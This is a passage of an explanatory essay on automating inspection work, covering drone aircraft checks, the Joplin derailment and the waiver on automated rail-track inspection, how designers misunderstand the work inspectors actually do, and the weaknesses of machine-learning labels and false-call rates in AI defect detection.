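Drones have got further. In 2014 easyJet and the University of Bristol flew a remotely controlled drone to look for lightning damage on aircraft, and two companies, Donecle and Mainblades, now sell drone inspections. Drones mostly carry ordinary cameras, and those that can hold an ultrasonic probe against the surface are still at the research stage. Drones have a practical advantage even if their inspections are no more accurate than an engineer's, because nobody has to work at height.

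The use of drones is also narrow. Airbus allows them in its A320 manual only for finding lightning strikes. The damage is visible on the outside of the aircraft, so a camera misses relatively little that an engineer on a platform would use. Other items in the same maintenance visit need different equipment. Of the routine checks they consider suitable for robots, Plastropoulos and colleagues assign flaps and ailerons to aerial machines but leaks in the wheel wells to machines on the ground. A drone can be useful for one well-chosen item even though it could not replace the whole walk round.

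### Joplin, where the patrols were not enough

On railways, by contrast, human inspection has sometimes failed where a machine might have done better. US rules require railroads to inspect busy main lines by eye twice a week. On 25 September 2021 an Amtrak passenger train derailed on a curve near Joplin, Montana, on track owned by the freight railroad BNSF. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment for injuries.

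The NTSB (2023) found a combination of faults, including worn rail, a bolted joint that sank under the weight of trains, unstable ground and track that had shifted sideways. None of the track conditions it blamed broke federal safety standards by itself. The standards mostly limit one condition at a time, much as the programmer's rule in the nick example checked one zone at a time. The investigators had asked the regulator in 2014 to set limits for combinations, but the regulator had still not done so.

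The track inspector had last covered the curve two days before the 2021 Amtrak derailment in Montana. On the day of that inspection, he was responsible for 126.8 miles of track and worked 13 and a half hours, after shifts of 16 hours and 12 hours 45 minutes. A rule that calls for two inspections a week is a poor guide to what an inspector can notice at that pace. Investigators thought his workload had likely prevented him from inspecting the area on foot, according to the Associated Press' *Investigators say poor track conditions caused a 2021 Amtrak derailment in Montana* (2023).

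A walking inspection might have caught the worn rail and the bad joint, which had developed over time, but probably not the sideways shift. Video from earlier trains shows that the track was less than an inch out of line at 1:30 on the afternoon of the accident and about three inches out some ten minutes later. The train derailed a little over two hours after that. The NTSB concluded that the required patrols were unlikely to have detected such a rapid change, and that sensors on the trains could have done so in time for BNSF to act. BNSF had such sensors on a few locomotives, and one had crossed the curve five days before the accident, when there was nothing yet to detect.

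The investigators recommended that the large railroads fit these sensors to all trains on main lines. The Independent's *Montana train derailment report renews calls for automated systems* notes that equipping tens of thousands of locomotives could cost too much, and that a sensor might not have caught this combination of flaws. Cost may therefore explain why a machine is not in service, whether or not it works well.

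The NTSB did not want the sensors to replace inspectors. It wrote that automated inspections give detailed information on specific measurements but "do not capture the diverse array of unique track hazards" that people can detect (quoted in FreightWaves' *NTSB*). After the accident, BNSF replaced the rails in the curve and removed the joints.

### The dispute over halving the patrols

Since Joplin, the railroads have been asking to do less human inspection and proposing to use track geometry systems, which travel over the line and measure the distance between the rails, their height, alignment and any twist. The Association of American Railroads petitioned for a waiver in April 2025. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, granted part of it on 5 December 2025.

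| | What the railroads asked for | What the regulator granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, currently two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Required trips over each track, currently one every two weeks | One a month | No change |
| Automated geometry measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Most serious geometry defects | Fix within 48 hours | Protect trains as soon as notified |
| Other geometry defects | Fix within 72 hours | Protect trains within 24 hours |
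| If the track has too many geometry defects | Return to full patrols after two months | Return to full patrols the next inspection week |

The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, objects that the machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can find the rest, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). A critic quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet hostile to the waiver, lists defects a geometry car cannot detect, such as broken joint bars, washouts, defective ties and missing fasteners. Inspectors also told the regulator that experience is valuable at switches. The weekly patrol matters especially on diverging routes and crossover tracks, where the waiver does not require railroads to run the monthly geometry measurement.

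The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which supported the waiver, points out in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that the union has an interest in keeping inspectors' jobs. The union's figure also counts defects regardless of how dangerous they are. By the NTSB's count, track geometry caused 35 of the 97 track-caused derailments (36%) on US main lines in 2021. Geometry is therefore more important than the union's figure suggests, but most of these derailments had other causes.

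In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, Cardwell (2025) says that members' photographs, reports and videos of what they find gave the union the means to fight the proposal. This material is work-as-disclosed, and workers chose what to send. It is good evidence that patrols find defects the machines miss, but weaker evidence on whether one patrol a week would find them too late.

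The railroads argue that machines find things people miss. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) makes the same case. Joplin supports it, at least for faults that develop between patrols. In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter, senators who opposed the petition favoured the technology but objected to relying on it too much. Both sides therefore support adding machines but disagree about what may be taken away in return.

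The Federal Railroad Administration approved earlier test programmes at all the large freight railroads in 2018, but several of them never cut their visual inspections below the legal minimum. Trials of that kind can show that geometry measurement finds defects, but not that a railroad can safely do fewer visual inspections, as the agency acknowledges in its decision. An advisory group met 11 times to review the results and closed in 2024 without agreement.

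Recent derailments do not settle it either. Four trains have derailed in 2026 on Norfolk Southern's track just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced human inspections in the region and used automated ones to supplement them. The derailments therefore can't be blamed on fewer human inspections.

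### BNSF's programme and what was different about it

BNSF, whose track failed at Joplin, also runs what is arguably the most successful automated programme. Since February 2021 it has operated under its own waiver, combining geometry measurement with reduced visual inspection. In its 2025 decision, the Federal Railroad Administration reported no problems with BNSF meeting its deadlines for dealing with defects, and adopted BNSF's deadlines and safety thresholds for the national waiver.

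The thresholds allow at most 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested and at most one serious defect per 1,000 miles. A defect is serious if trains would have to slow by two or more speed classes for the track to comply with the standards. A railroad that exceeds either limit must go back to two patrols a week until it meets both again.

The machine's task is easier than the thermal imaging of fan blades, because the distance between two rails is a number that can be compared with a limit, whereas a warm spot has to be interpreted. The national waiver also requires a qualified person to review the data and someone to go out and measure every defect on the track, so the reviewers can find out whether the machine was right, which the imaging inspectors never could. People still patrol every week, and the railroad knows in advance what will happen if the track gets worse.

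The regulator also tried to anticipate how people would behave under the new rules. Slower trains can run safely on rougher track, so lowering the speed limit on a stretch of track makes the same measurements acceptable. A railroad could reduce its defect count without repairing anything by slowing its trains just before the geometry run and lifting the restriction afterwards. The decision forbids this and requires railroads to produce maintenance records on request.

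BNSF's success is still limited. The regulator concluded from its data and the earlier trials only that automated measurement had "potential safety benefits". In 2024 it refused to let BNSF expand its programme, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. Staying in service and meeting deadlines also does not prove that derailments have fallen.

The thresholds are also incomplete because they count only geometry defects. Broken joint bars and missing fasteners could accumulate without triggering a return to full patrols. The regulator can still pause the waiver, but it would have to learn of the problem from the remaining weekly patrols, its own inspectors or a derailment.

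## Why designers miss the difference

The engineers building SARA knew they did not fully understand the inspectors' job, and one admitted to imagining how the inspector worked. Designers in this position miss much of the work-as-done, mostly for reasons that would also affect a careful engineer.

### Designers seldom see the job

Cabour held four interviews with SARA's design teams about what they needed to know, three with the people building the hardware and software and one with the group that analysed three-dimensional images of flaws. The engineer who spoke of imagining the inspector added that colleagues needed to understand the rules better "and see them in practice". The automation manager, whose team rarely did fieldwork, said they were used to getting "snippets of fuzzy data" over a long period.

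The team sent its questions to the client company, so the answers may have come from a manager or a manufacturing engineer who had never inspected a blade. The team then had to guess what the answers left out, and a guess consistent with them is hard to tell from a fact.

These statements come from five people on one project and were published to show that design needs fieldwork. But the engineers had little to gain by admitting they were guessing, which makes the admission more credible.

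Such guesses can lead to accidents, as cases from other industries show. Das, Chung and colleagues (2001), in *Developing a Database to Alleviate the Presence of Mutual Misconceptions*, analysed 50 accidents for false beliefs that designers and operators held about each other. In one accident, a chemical reactor system exploded. Its ingredients react only above 115°C and can explode above 125°C. The pressure was rising, a sign that the reaction had not started, so the operator decided that the thermometer was reading too low and added heat. According to the analysis, the designer had assumed that operators would run the reactor only when every instrument worked, and that they would diagnose any fault correctly. The designer had therefore given them no direct way to measure conditions inside the reactor. Such a measurement might have let the operator check the thermometer.

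Das and colleagues suggest that designers may form such beliefs because they lack access to the right people. However, they inferred the designers' beliefs from published accident histories and could not confirm them. *Mutual misconceptions between designers and operators of hazardous installations*, a summary of related research from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers false beliefs that designers and operators hold about each other and calls them central to many accidents.

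Sometimes neither designers nor operators could avoid the problem alone. *Distributed Cognition and Human Factors Failures in Operating and Design Processes* (Busby, Hughes et al., 2001) describes an undersea explosion in which worn hoses played a part. Nobody had specified a service life for the hoses, so nobody had changed them. The designers knew what a hose must withstand, but only the operators knew the conditions it worked in. To set a service life, the designers would have had to guess at those conditions. By leaving it out, they assumed that operators had time to monitor the hoses.

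### Documents are at hand and carry legal weight

Designers can get the manual even when they can't visit the shop. Cabour's team started with the written procedures and found them easy to analyse because their writers had arranged them as tasks and sub-tasks. A document arranged this way already looks to a programmer like the outline of a program.

In aircraft repair, documents also have authority. A designer can justify a limit copied from the manual by citing the page, but to copy an inspector's habit, the designer has to show that it is safe, and probably nobody has tested it. Some habits, such as sanding away a doubtful mark without recording it, could hardly go into an approved machine at all. It is therefore safer for designers to build what the manual says, even if they suspect that inspectors do more. The SARA engineers did not give this as a reason, so it is an inference, but it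 fits the fact that they asked about flaws for which the manual gives no limit and not about what else inspectors did where it gave one.

Designers can go wrong by relying on approved documents, even when they apply them correctly. Busby and colleagues discuss an offshore platform that capsized. Its designers had followed standards for dividing a structure into watertight compartments, but these seem to have been unsuitable for that kind of platform. As a result, they overlooked that it might tip partway and stay there, in a position where the crew could not launch the lifeboats. They also based their estimate of the force of the waves on experience with ships, and it was too low. Both the standards and the basis for the estimate came from other conditions, and the designers apparently did not check whether they still applied.

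Documents also go out of date. A French government office used software to look for anomalies in case files. Its developers had based it on the regulations in force in 2021. In 2023, staff told researchers that the rules had since changed and were changing again, and they wondered whether they or the software would be responsible for keeping up. The example comes from *Etude des impacts de l'IA sur le travail* (Borel, 2024), which reports the results of an inquiry by LaborIA, a laboratory set up by the French labour ministry and the research institute Inria. The researchers surveyed 250 decision-makers at companies with more than 50 employees, followed 10 managers of AI projects for six to nine months, and observed people using AI at six workplaces.

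### Experts cannot state much of what they know

A designer who does reach an inspector will usually start by asking questions, which works poorly for tacit knowledge. Cabour's team found that ordinary interviews gave them general and explicit knowledge of inspection, but that they needed the sessions with notes and recordings to get the tacit knowledge. The SARA engineers' usual method, sending questions to the client, is even less likely to uncover it.

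Experts may also not know which parts of their knowledge the designers lack. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of experts who helped set the criteria for judging an AI system. The developers used a language model as a judge to score the system's output. The experts struggled to understand what the developers wanted from them, and only began to grasp the judge's role when they saw sample scores with its explanations. Similarly, an inspector who has never seen what a scanner records may not think to mention the raised metal around a nick, since anyone can feel it.

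Designers also have unstated beliefs. *In what ways are designers' and operators' reasonable-world assumptions not reasonable assumptions?* (2003) uses accident reports to identify assumptions that people never voiced but that their actions implied. Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003) did similar work on about 60 offshore accidents and incidents in *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*. An engineer can't ask an inspector to correct a belief the engineer has never put into words, so even a long conversation may leave it unchanged.

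### Workers hide what could get them into trouble

Some inspectors could describe an adjustment but have reason not to. Sanding a blade, for example, is officially a polisher's job. If a designer's question reaches the inspector through the employer, the safe answer is to describe the procedure, so the work-as-disclosed matches the manual. Cabour's team learned of the sanding by watching. The team also asked inspectors for consent before each session and kept their names confidential. Inspectors don't have these protections when an engineer questions the client.

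In *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, Busby and Hughes (2003) studied the 50 most recent reports in a public collection of oil-drilling accidents and identified 116 safety barriers, such as guards, rules and cut-off switches, that had failed or been missing. They suggest that designers learn too little from such reports because of attribution bias, the tendency to explain other people's mistakes by their character rather than their situation. A designer who blames an accident on a foolish operator has no reason to change the design. By contrast, Busby, Hughes and other colleagues observed in 2001 that designers who make mistakes while rushing through computer-aided design work typically blame the software for giving too little feedback.

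Interviews with AI developers provide more direct evidence. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building systems for places with few resources. The developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors, whose job was to perform standard, repeatable tasks. They blamed poor data on workers being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to improve it by disciplining them. Some workers may have been careless, but a developer who treats every departure from the instructions as bad work will also discard the skilled departures, and workers who expect discipline will stop reporting either kind. These settings differ greatly from an engine shop with licensed parts and a review board, so the study shows that developers can think this way, not that SARA's engineers did.

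*What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a broader review of how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert", points to neglect more than contempt. It found that researchers often do not specify the expertise at all. It also notes that experts usually join projects that others have started, which limits what they can change.

In one of the LaborIA cases, a public body used software that flagged irregularities in job offers. One employee said that 90% of the alerts were false, because the software did not recognise that nearly every job in that sector required a particular authorisation. A manager partly attributed staff disagreements with the software to new advisers who had received no training for the job. Either could be right about a given alert, but a designer who heard only from the manager would order more training.

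None of these studies measures how often inspectors conceal an adjustment, and that frequency would be hard to measure. Fear is only one reason people stay silent. At another public body, which ran a chatbot for personnel questions, few staff volunteered to help improve it. Borel attributes this mainly to the lack of recognition for the work, and one staff member complained that "they never ask us anything".

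### Contracts and milestones reward the parts

SARA's partners divided the project among several teams. One built the hardware, software and user interface and integrated the system, another worked on computer vision, and a third studied what data the company would need. The client supplied the requirements. Under an arrangement like this, a team can meet its milestone with a good classifier or a good scan. But none of these deliverables will include the fact that a blade has been peened six times unless someone writes it into the requirements.

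Cabour's team accepted the existing plan. They read the project's proposal and progress charts to find out which designers had to deliver what, and when, and concentrated on what those designers needed. As a result, which parts of the work anyone studied depended partly on the project's milestones.

The capsized platform shows how a divided job can go wrong even when each piece of work could have passed its own check. After the main design was complete, somebody added a fitting. This broke an assumption in the earlier stress analysis, but nobody noticed or repeated the analysis.

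What managers want from a project also shapes what designers look for. Among the 42 companies in the LaborIA survey that already used AI, 81% of decision-makers cited fewer errors as a reason, 75% better employee performance and 74% less tedious work, though respondents may have rationalised their reasons afterwards. The head of AI at a car maker said that executives don't follow the details of machine learning, so the team wins their approval with a story, for example that the system will predict defects before they occur. This commits the team to a result before anyone has studied the work.

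At the aviation company in the inquiry, technicians used AI to detect defects in aircraft engines. It regularly flagged minor defects, which produced many false calls that the technicians had to sort out. One technician believed that the supplier controlled a precision setting, and disliked the level it had chosen. The technicians wanted a say in that setting. A supplier whose contract rewards the detection rate would have reason to keep the system sensitive, because somebody else has to deal with the false calls. But Borel does not report the contract's terms, and the supplier may just have been cautious about missing a dangerous flaw. This cause has the least direct evidence of all, since none of these studies examined the contracts.

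### Field findings arrive in a form engineers cannot use

In some projects, a researcher visits the shop floor but the findings still don't reach the design. Cabour and colleagues cite earlier work showing that designers often receive field data as pure description, with no indication of how to use it. An engineer can't program "inspectors take the blade's history into account" without knowing which fact in the history matters, where the shop stores it, what value changes the ruling and what happens then. For example, if a repair requires peening and the blade has already reached its peening limit, the software must send the blade to the review board.

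The researchers therefore turned their notes into four kinds of diagram, including a decision tree for choosing repairs and a chart of the signs that distinguish one flaw from another. They agreed the formats with the engineers in two further interviews. The automation manager said that a diagram "for us is just wow".

The project's computer-vision researcher said that a team that did not understand how inspectors classify flaws was "shooting in the dark". From the chart of flaws, the researcher saw that the software could analyse the metal around a mark as well as the mark's shape, and might then be able to separate nicks from dents. This was a plan, not a test result, but the chart had changed what the researcher intended to build.

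Cabour and his co-authors had developed the diagrams, so they had an interest in showing that prose fails. The engineers' reactions support their view, but come from only a few interviews. A tree diagram with clean branches also does not show an inspector hesitating, weighing several weak signs and asking a colleague, and an engineer who was not there may mistake it for the whole job.

### The future job does not exist yet

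Automation changes the inspection job, so even a perfect account of how it is done today would not describe the work designers have to support. Nobody has done that work yet, so designers cannot observe it or consult anyone experienced in it. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering call this the envisioned world problem.

SARA was the first system of its kind, as far as its developers knew, so they could not study a similar one. They learned from fieldwork on the old job which facts would still matter, such as a limit on repairs. They learned much less about how an inspector would treat a ruling on a screen, or what polishers would do with more repair orders. The researchers made reasoned predictions about both, but the lockout at the plant prevented the trials that could have tested them.

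People also form new habits in response to a new device. Busby and Hughes describe a heavy watertight door whose designer made it close slowly so that anybody in the doorway would have time to get out. Because the door was slow, people in a hurry opened it only partway. The gap then closed sooner than the designer had planned, and the door crushed someone. Watching people use the old door would not have revealed this habit, because the new door's slowness caused it.

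Busby and Hughes suggest why designers find such responses hard to predict. Designers start from a purpose, choose a function that serves it, and then choose a mechanism. Operators see the mechanism and decide for themselves what it is for. In another accident, a designer had added an automatic cut-off in case an operator forgot to stop filling a vessel. The operator relied on it to stop the filling and left to do something else. Both understood what the cut-off did, but the operator did not treat it as a backup. Inspectors could likewise rely on a scanner intended as a second check and search less carefully themselves.

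The new job also includes work that appears only after the machine arrives. At the workplaces LaborIA studied, nobody had planned for the upkeep of the AI systems, and staff discovered the need for it as they ran into errors. Technicians at the aviation company knew of unusual defects that the AI missed, and they helped to teach it. One described their role as the AI's apprentice-master.

A tool's users can also differ from the people its designers had in mind. In a hospital that Borel followed, managers had intended an AI tool for medical images to support radiologists in emergency departments. Emergency doctors were also using its results, and they lacked the radiologists' skill at recognising false positives.

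A short trial may not reveal that AI is eroding people's expertise. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists. Early operational gains hid subtler harm, and the paper concludes that AI can improve people's performance while eroding the expertise behind it. A project that measured only the first few months' output would have recorded a success.

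### Whether designers simplify on purpose

Designers may instead know about the gap and leave it alone because closing it would take too much time and money. This explanation has considerable support. SARA's engineers said openly that they were guessing. The fieldwork in Montréal took more than a year and covered only a small fraction of the shop's parts. In the LaborIA survey, the obstacles decision-makers met most often were investment costs, a lack of in-house expertise and compatibility with existing tools.

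In their 2001 study of offshore accidents, Busby and colleagues add that the cause of a failure "is often also the source of productive effort". Engineers finish projects in a reasonable time because they reuse standards and methods from elsewhere instead of working out every wave load from first principles. Transferring a practice from one field to another contributed to the loss of the oil platform *Alexander Kielland*, but similar transfers have produced admired inventions.

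The explanation can be partly tested. Designers who had simplified knowingly could name what they had left out, and learning more about the work would not change their plans. The SARA engineers knew that something was missing but had to ask what it was, and the computer-vision researcher changed direction after finding out. Cost doesn't explain some of the accidents either. In one of the drilling cases, a crane's limit switches cut the power when the boom reached the edge of its safe range. The boom then crept past the limit, and the crane toppled. The designer seems never to have considered that the boom could move without power.

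Accident reports are a biased sample for this purpose, because a well-judged shortcut seldom leads to an accident. Busby and Hughes say that barriers work more often than not. Designers therefore probably make many sound simplifications that no study of failures would pick up.

Developers at the hospital in the LaborIA inquiry considered a tool to detect multiple sclerosis in brain scans, but dropped it as too expensive and of little use. Radiologists said they always saw fractures but sometimes missed dislocations, so the developers added dislocations, which they had not planned to include. They could weigh cost against usefulness because they had studied how the medical teams worked.

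This suggests that the rival account is right that teams skip fieldwork because of its cost, but that cost doesn't explain what they then leave out. Teams usually leave out peening limits because nobody on the team knew the limits existed. A team can't judge how much an omission matters until it has some idea of what it is omitting, and a few days of observation may be enough for that.

The calculation also depends on whose costs are counted. The time spent sorting false calls, updating the software's rules and doing extra polishing comes out of the shop's budget, not the project's, so a simplification can save the project team money while raising costs for the company that buys the system.

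### What better information would cure

Some of these causes would largely disappear if designers knew more, but others would remain because someone has a reason to withhold or ignore the information.

| Cause | Effect of better information | Change needed in contracts or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Designers seldom see the job | Cures most of it | The project must pay for visits, and the client must allow them |
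| Documents are at hand and carry legal weight | Shows where the manual is silent | The manufacturer or regulator must approve any rule that is not in the manual |
| Experts cannot state what they know | Cures much of it, if designers watch as well as ask | Few |
| Workers hide adjustments | Little, because the information does not arrive | Employers must let workers describe adjustments without penalty |
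| Contracts reward components | Little | Payment and acceptance must depend on the whole inspection |
| Findings arrive as prose | Cures it, if the findings arrive before the design is fixed | Few |
| The future job does not exist yet | Narrows the guesses | The budget must cover trials and later changes |

The LaborIA cases suggest that workers' knowledge has little effect on a system's design unless they have the authority to act on it. Technicians at the aviation company knew what was wrong with the sensitivity setting and wanted to help choose a better one, but they had joined the project late and could not change it themselves. The hospital's radiologists had similar knowledge of what they could see for themselves and what they needed help with, and they could influence what the developers built.

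A shop can uncover hidden adjustments by promising not to punish anyone for describing how they work, but it will sometimes hear about a dangerous practice, such as sanding that could smear metal over a crack. It then has to stop the practice without punishing the person who mentioned it, or other inspectors will describe the written procedure instead of what they actually do.

*Reducing the Gap Between Designers and Users*, by Laursen, Smoker and colleagues, compares designers' models of air traffic control with those of the controllers who do the work. They write for the controllers' international federation, so they are hardly neutral, but their subtitle, "Why Are Aviation Practitioners Here Again?", is a fair question. Aviation has discussed this gap before, and if ignorance were its only cause, decades of explaining the work to designers should have narrowed it more than they have.

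## Whether learning from examples removes the problem

Decades of explaining the work to designers have not closed the gap, so machine learning is appealing as a way to avoid describing the work at all. Engineers collect many examples, each with the right answer, called a label, attached. A program then adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. An engineer who trains a program on inspectors' decisions doesn't need a task model, so nothing can be left out of one.

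Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, contrast this hope with the record of older "expert systems". Their builders had to write down experts' knowledge in a form a computer could use, and much of that knowledge was tacit. The case for learning from examples has three steps:

1. Inspectors' rulings reflect everything they use to reach them, including what they cannot put into words.
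2. A program that learns to give the same rulings on the same parts has picked up the effect of that knowledge.
3. Nobody has to state the knowledge, so gaps in manuals and interviews no longer matter.

This is a good argument for anything a camera can see. Inspectors tell a nick from a dent by weighing several fuzzy signs, and a programmer would have to decide how much weight to give a raised rim against a soft edge. A trained program learns those weights from examples. It may also use signs that people don't. A manager at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied said one tool for reading mammograms used the image's texture "much more than the radiologists are capable of doing".

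The second step holds only if the program receives the information the inspectors had and the labels record rulings that inspectors made in their normal way. A set of labelled photographs can fail to meet either condition.

### What the data leave out

A typical training example for a flaw detector is an image with a box drawn around the flaw and a category such as "nick". It does not include the feel of the edge or the blade's repair history.

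Suppose 100 blades have nicks that look identical in photographs (the numbers are invented). Inspectors send 80 to the polisher and 20 to the review board, because those 20 have already had all the peening they are allowed. A program given only the photographs cannot tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is answer "polish" every time, which is right for the 80 and wrong for the 20. More photographs or a sharper camera would not help, because the images don't show how much peening a blade has had.

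Doctors at the hospital raised the same objection to a breast ultrasound tool that worked from two cropped images of a lump. One said it ignored clinical variables "which are so very important".

Engineers can add some of the missing information to the data, including a part's history and sensor readings other than images. Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method* describes software that reads borescope images of turbine blades, and a growing database that includes historical inspection data. This is the company's own description and gives no evidence that the history improves rulings. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen-hood factory in Turkey that logs sound and electrical measurements along with its images.

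A system that learns from examples can use any information that somebody records. But an engineer has to know that the number of past peenings matters before adding it to the data, and designers who wrote specifications from the manual lacked this kind of knowledge.

Conversations and reasons are harder to add. The label "repair" is the same whether the inspector measured the flaw, asked a polisher how much metal the tool would remove, or knew that a planned repair would remove the mark anyway. A program trained on that label can learn that the inspector chose "repair", but not what would have changed the decision.

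### How experts make the labels

Developers often ask experts to label a set of images separately, rather than using rulings made on the shop floor. They treat these labels as "ground truth", the standard for both training and testing the program.

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing how a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, through 31 meetings. The developers reported high accuracy for every tool, in most cases as an AUC. This score measures how well a tool separates positive cases from negative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The hospital then tested the tools itself, using its own labels.

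| Tool | Developers' labels | Developers' score | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | One of four experts drew each outline and a neuroradiologist revised it | 0.79 to 0.91 (overlap with the experts' outline) | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two radiologists |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | Biopsy results | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist |
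| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Classifying lumps in breast ultrasound | Laboratory results, or a diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to doubt the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues explain that the labels contained only know-what (knowledge that people can write down, such as a diagnosis) and not know-how (the practice that experts use to reach it).

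The experts who labelled cases for the mammogram tool looked only at the current image, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the software, which had no other information. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and their profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The labels were therefore judgments made without information that experts would normally use.

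When an expert labels a picture for a developer, often at a desk and without the part, the label is a kind of work-as-disclosed. A ruling from a repair shop's records is closer to work-as-done, because an inspector made it on a real blade with all the usual information, but the records contain only the result.

Experts also disagree with each other. Developers deal with this by averaging the answers, taking a vote or letting a senior expert decide. If one radiologist puts a child's bone age at 10 and another at 12, averaging produces a label of 11, an answer neither of them gave. If two inspectors accept a blade and one rejects it, a majority vote results in the same label as three acceptances, so the data no longer show that the case was doubtful.

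Disagreement is considerable in engine inspection too. Aust and Pons (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, report that staff at an engine maintenance company agreed with their own earlier rulings on the same blades 82.5% of the time, and with each other 15.4% of the time. The 15.4% probably counts only blades on which everyone agreed, because two people judging blades by coin toss would agree half the time.

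Labels also reflect the standards of the place that made them. When the hospital tested the chest X-ray tool, it changed the label for one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal" because it did not want those patients moved up the queue. An engine shop that bought a detector trained on another shop's labels would get that shop's standard for what counts as a flaw.

Physical evidence makes better labels than opinion. Doctors can use biopsies, and engineers can cut up a blade to see whether it is cracked. But shops rarely cut up blades that looked sound. If an inspector misses a crack and the labels come from the shop's records, the cracked blade is labeled as good in the training data.

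The hospital study is limited evidence against the tools. It covers one hospital, and the managers judged the tools against labels they came to distrust, so it is unclear how much of the disappointing result was due to the tools. Software for medical images has also improved since 2019. In a recent review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies comparing people working with and without AI reported positive results, so imperfect labels evidently don't make a tool useless. The hospital itself went ahead with three of the five tools, including the X-ray sorter, partly because radiologists would still read every X-ray and a wrong position in the queue did less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

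### Twenty false calls for every flaw

A program trained on good labels still passes work on to somebody, and the amount depends on how rare flaws are. Suppose a set of blades has 10,000 zones to inspect and 10 of them contain a real flaw. A detector with a detection rate of 98% and a false-call rate of 2% would produce:

- 98% of 10 flawed zones, or 9.8 real flaws
- 2% of 9,990 sound zones, or 199.8 false calls

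It reports about 210 zones, and someone has to pick out the roughly 10 that have a flaw, or about 1 in 21.

The false calls outnumber the real detections because there are 999 sound zones for every flawed one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the ratio. For half of the reports to be real, the false-call rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

The detector still cuts the number of zones an inspector has to check from 10,000 to 210. But almost all of its reports will be wrong, and the inspector may come to expect that. In 2016, an inspector at Pratt & Whitney dismissed two spots that the software had flagged on a blade that later broke in flight.

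The 98% and 2% figures come from the 2012 review that Cabour and colleagues cite. A newer pair comes from a factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The software, working alone on photographs of circuit boards, found 92.9% of the defective boards, and its overall score implies a false-call rate of 1.7%. Applied to the 10,000 zones, these rates give about 9 real flaws and 174 false calls, or 1 real flaw in every 20 reports. The experiment used circuit boards rather than turbine blades and took place in 2021, so the two pairs don't show whether detectors have improved. But they show that quite different systems can leave about the same amount of work sorting real flaws from false calls.

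The same software was right in nine out of ten of its reports on its own test set. The set had 200 boards, 28 of them defective, and the published rates imply that the software found 26 of those and wrongly flagged 3 good boards. Only 1 report in 20 was right in the example, entirely because 0.1% of the items there were defective, compared with 14% in the test. The camera system that Rice and colleagues built for parked aircraft has the same problem. They found that 88% of its crack reports were right, but they measured this on 73 images collected to test crack detection. The share would be lower on a whole aircraft, where most images show no crack.

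False calls also tend to cluster. At the Turkish factory, the detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false calls on white hoods, where the lit icons on the control panel looked like surface damage. Workers on a run of white hoods would therefore see many more false calls than average. Engineers can find the cause of clustered errors and collect more training images of it more easily than they can for random errors.

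### People inspecting with and without AI

Senoner and colleagues tested how well people sort such reports. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience each judged the 200 photographs as good or defective, with about 10 seconds for each. All of them saw the software's score for each photograph, from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly assigned group also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked the suspicious area.

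| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the software would have done alone. They overruled it on 6.5% of the boards it had judged correctly, or about 13 boards each. Workers who saw the heatmap did so on 1.4%, or about 3 boards each. Both groups took about 5 seconds per board.

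Workers who saw the score corrected 86.4% of the software's mistakes, and those who saw the heatmap corrected 96.9%. However, the software was wrong on only about 5 boards, so this comparison is based on little data. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the software improved the workers' performance.

A parallel experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, had more mixed results. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score, 83.8% with the heatmap and 82.2% for the software alone. But radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while the software found 71.4%. Heatmaps can make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones, and the radiologists who had them corrected slightly fewer of the software's mistakes, 50.8% against 57.7%.

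The circuit boards are close to the ideal case for learning from examples, and are easier than engine blades. Nearly everything that matters, such as a missing component, is visible in the photograph. The company treats every defective board as scrap, so nobody has to check a repair history or choose between repairs.

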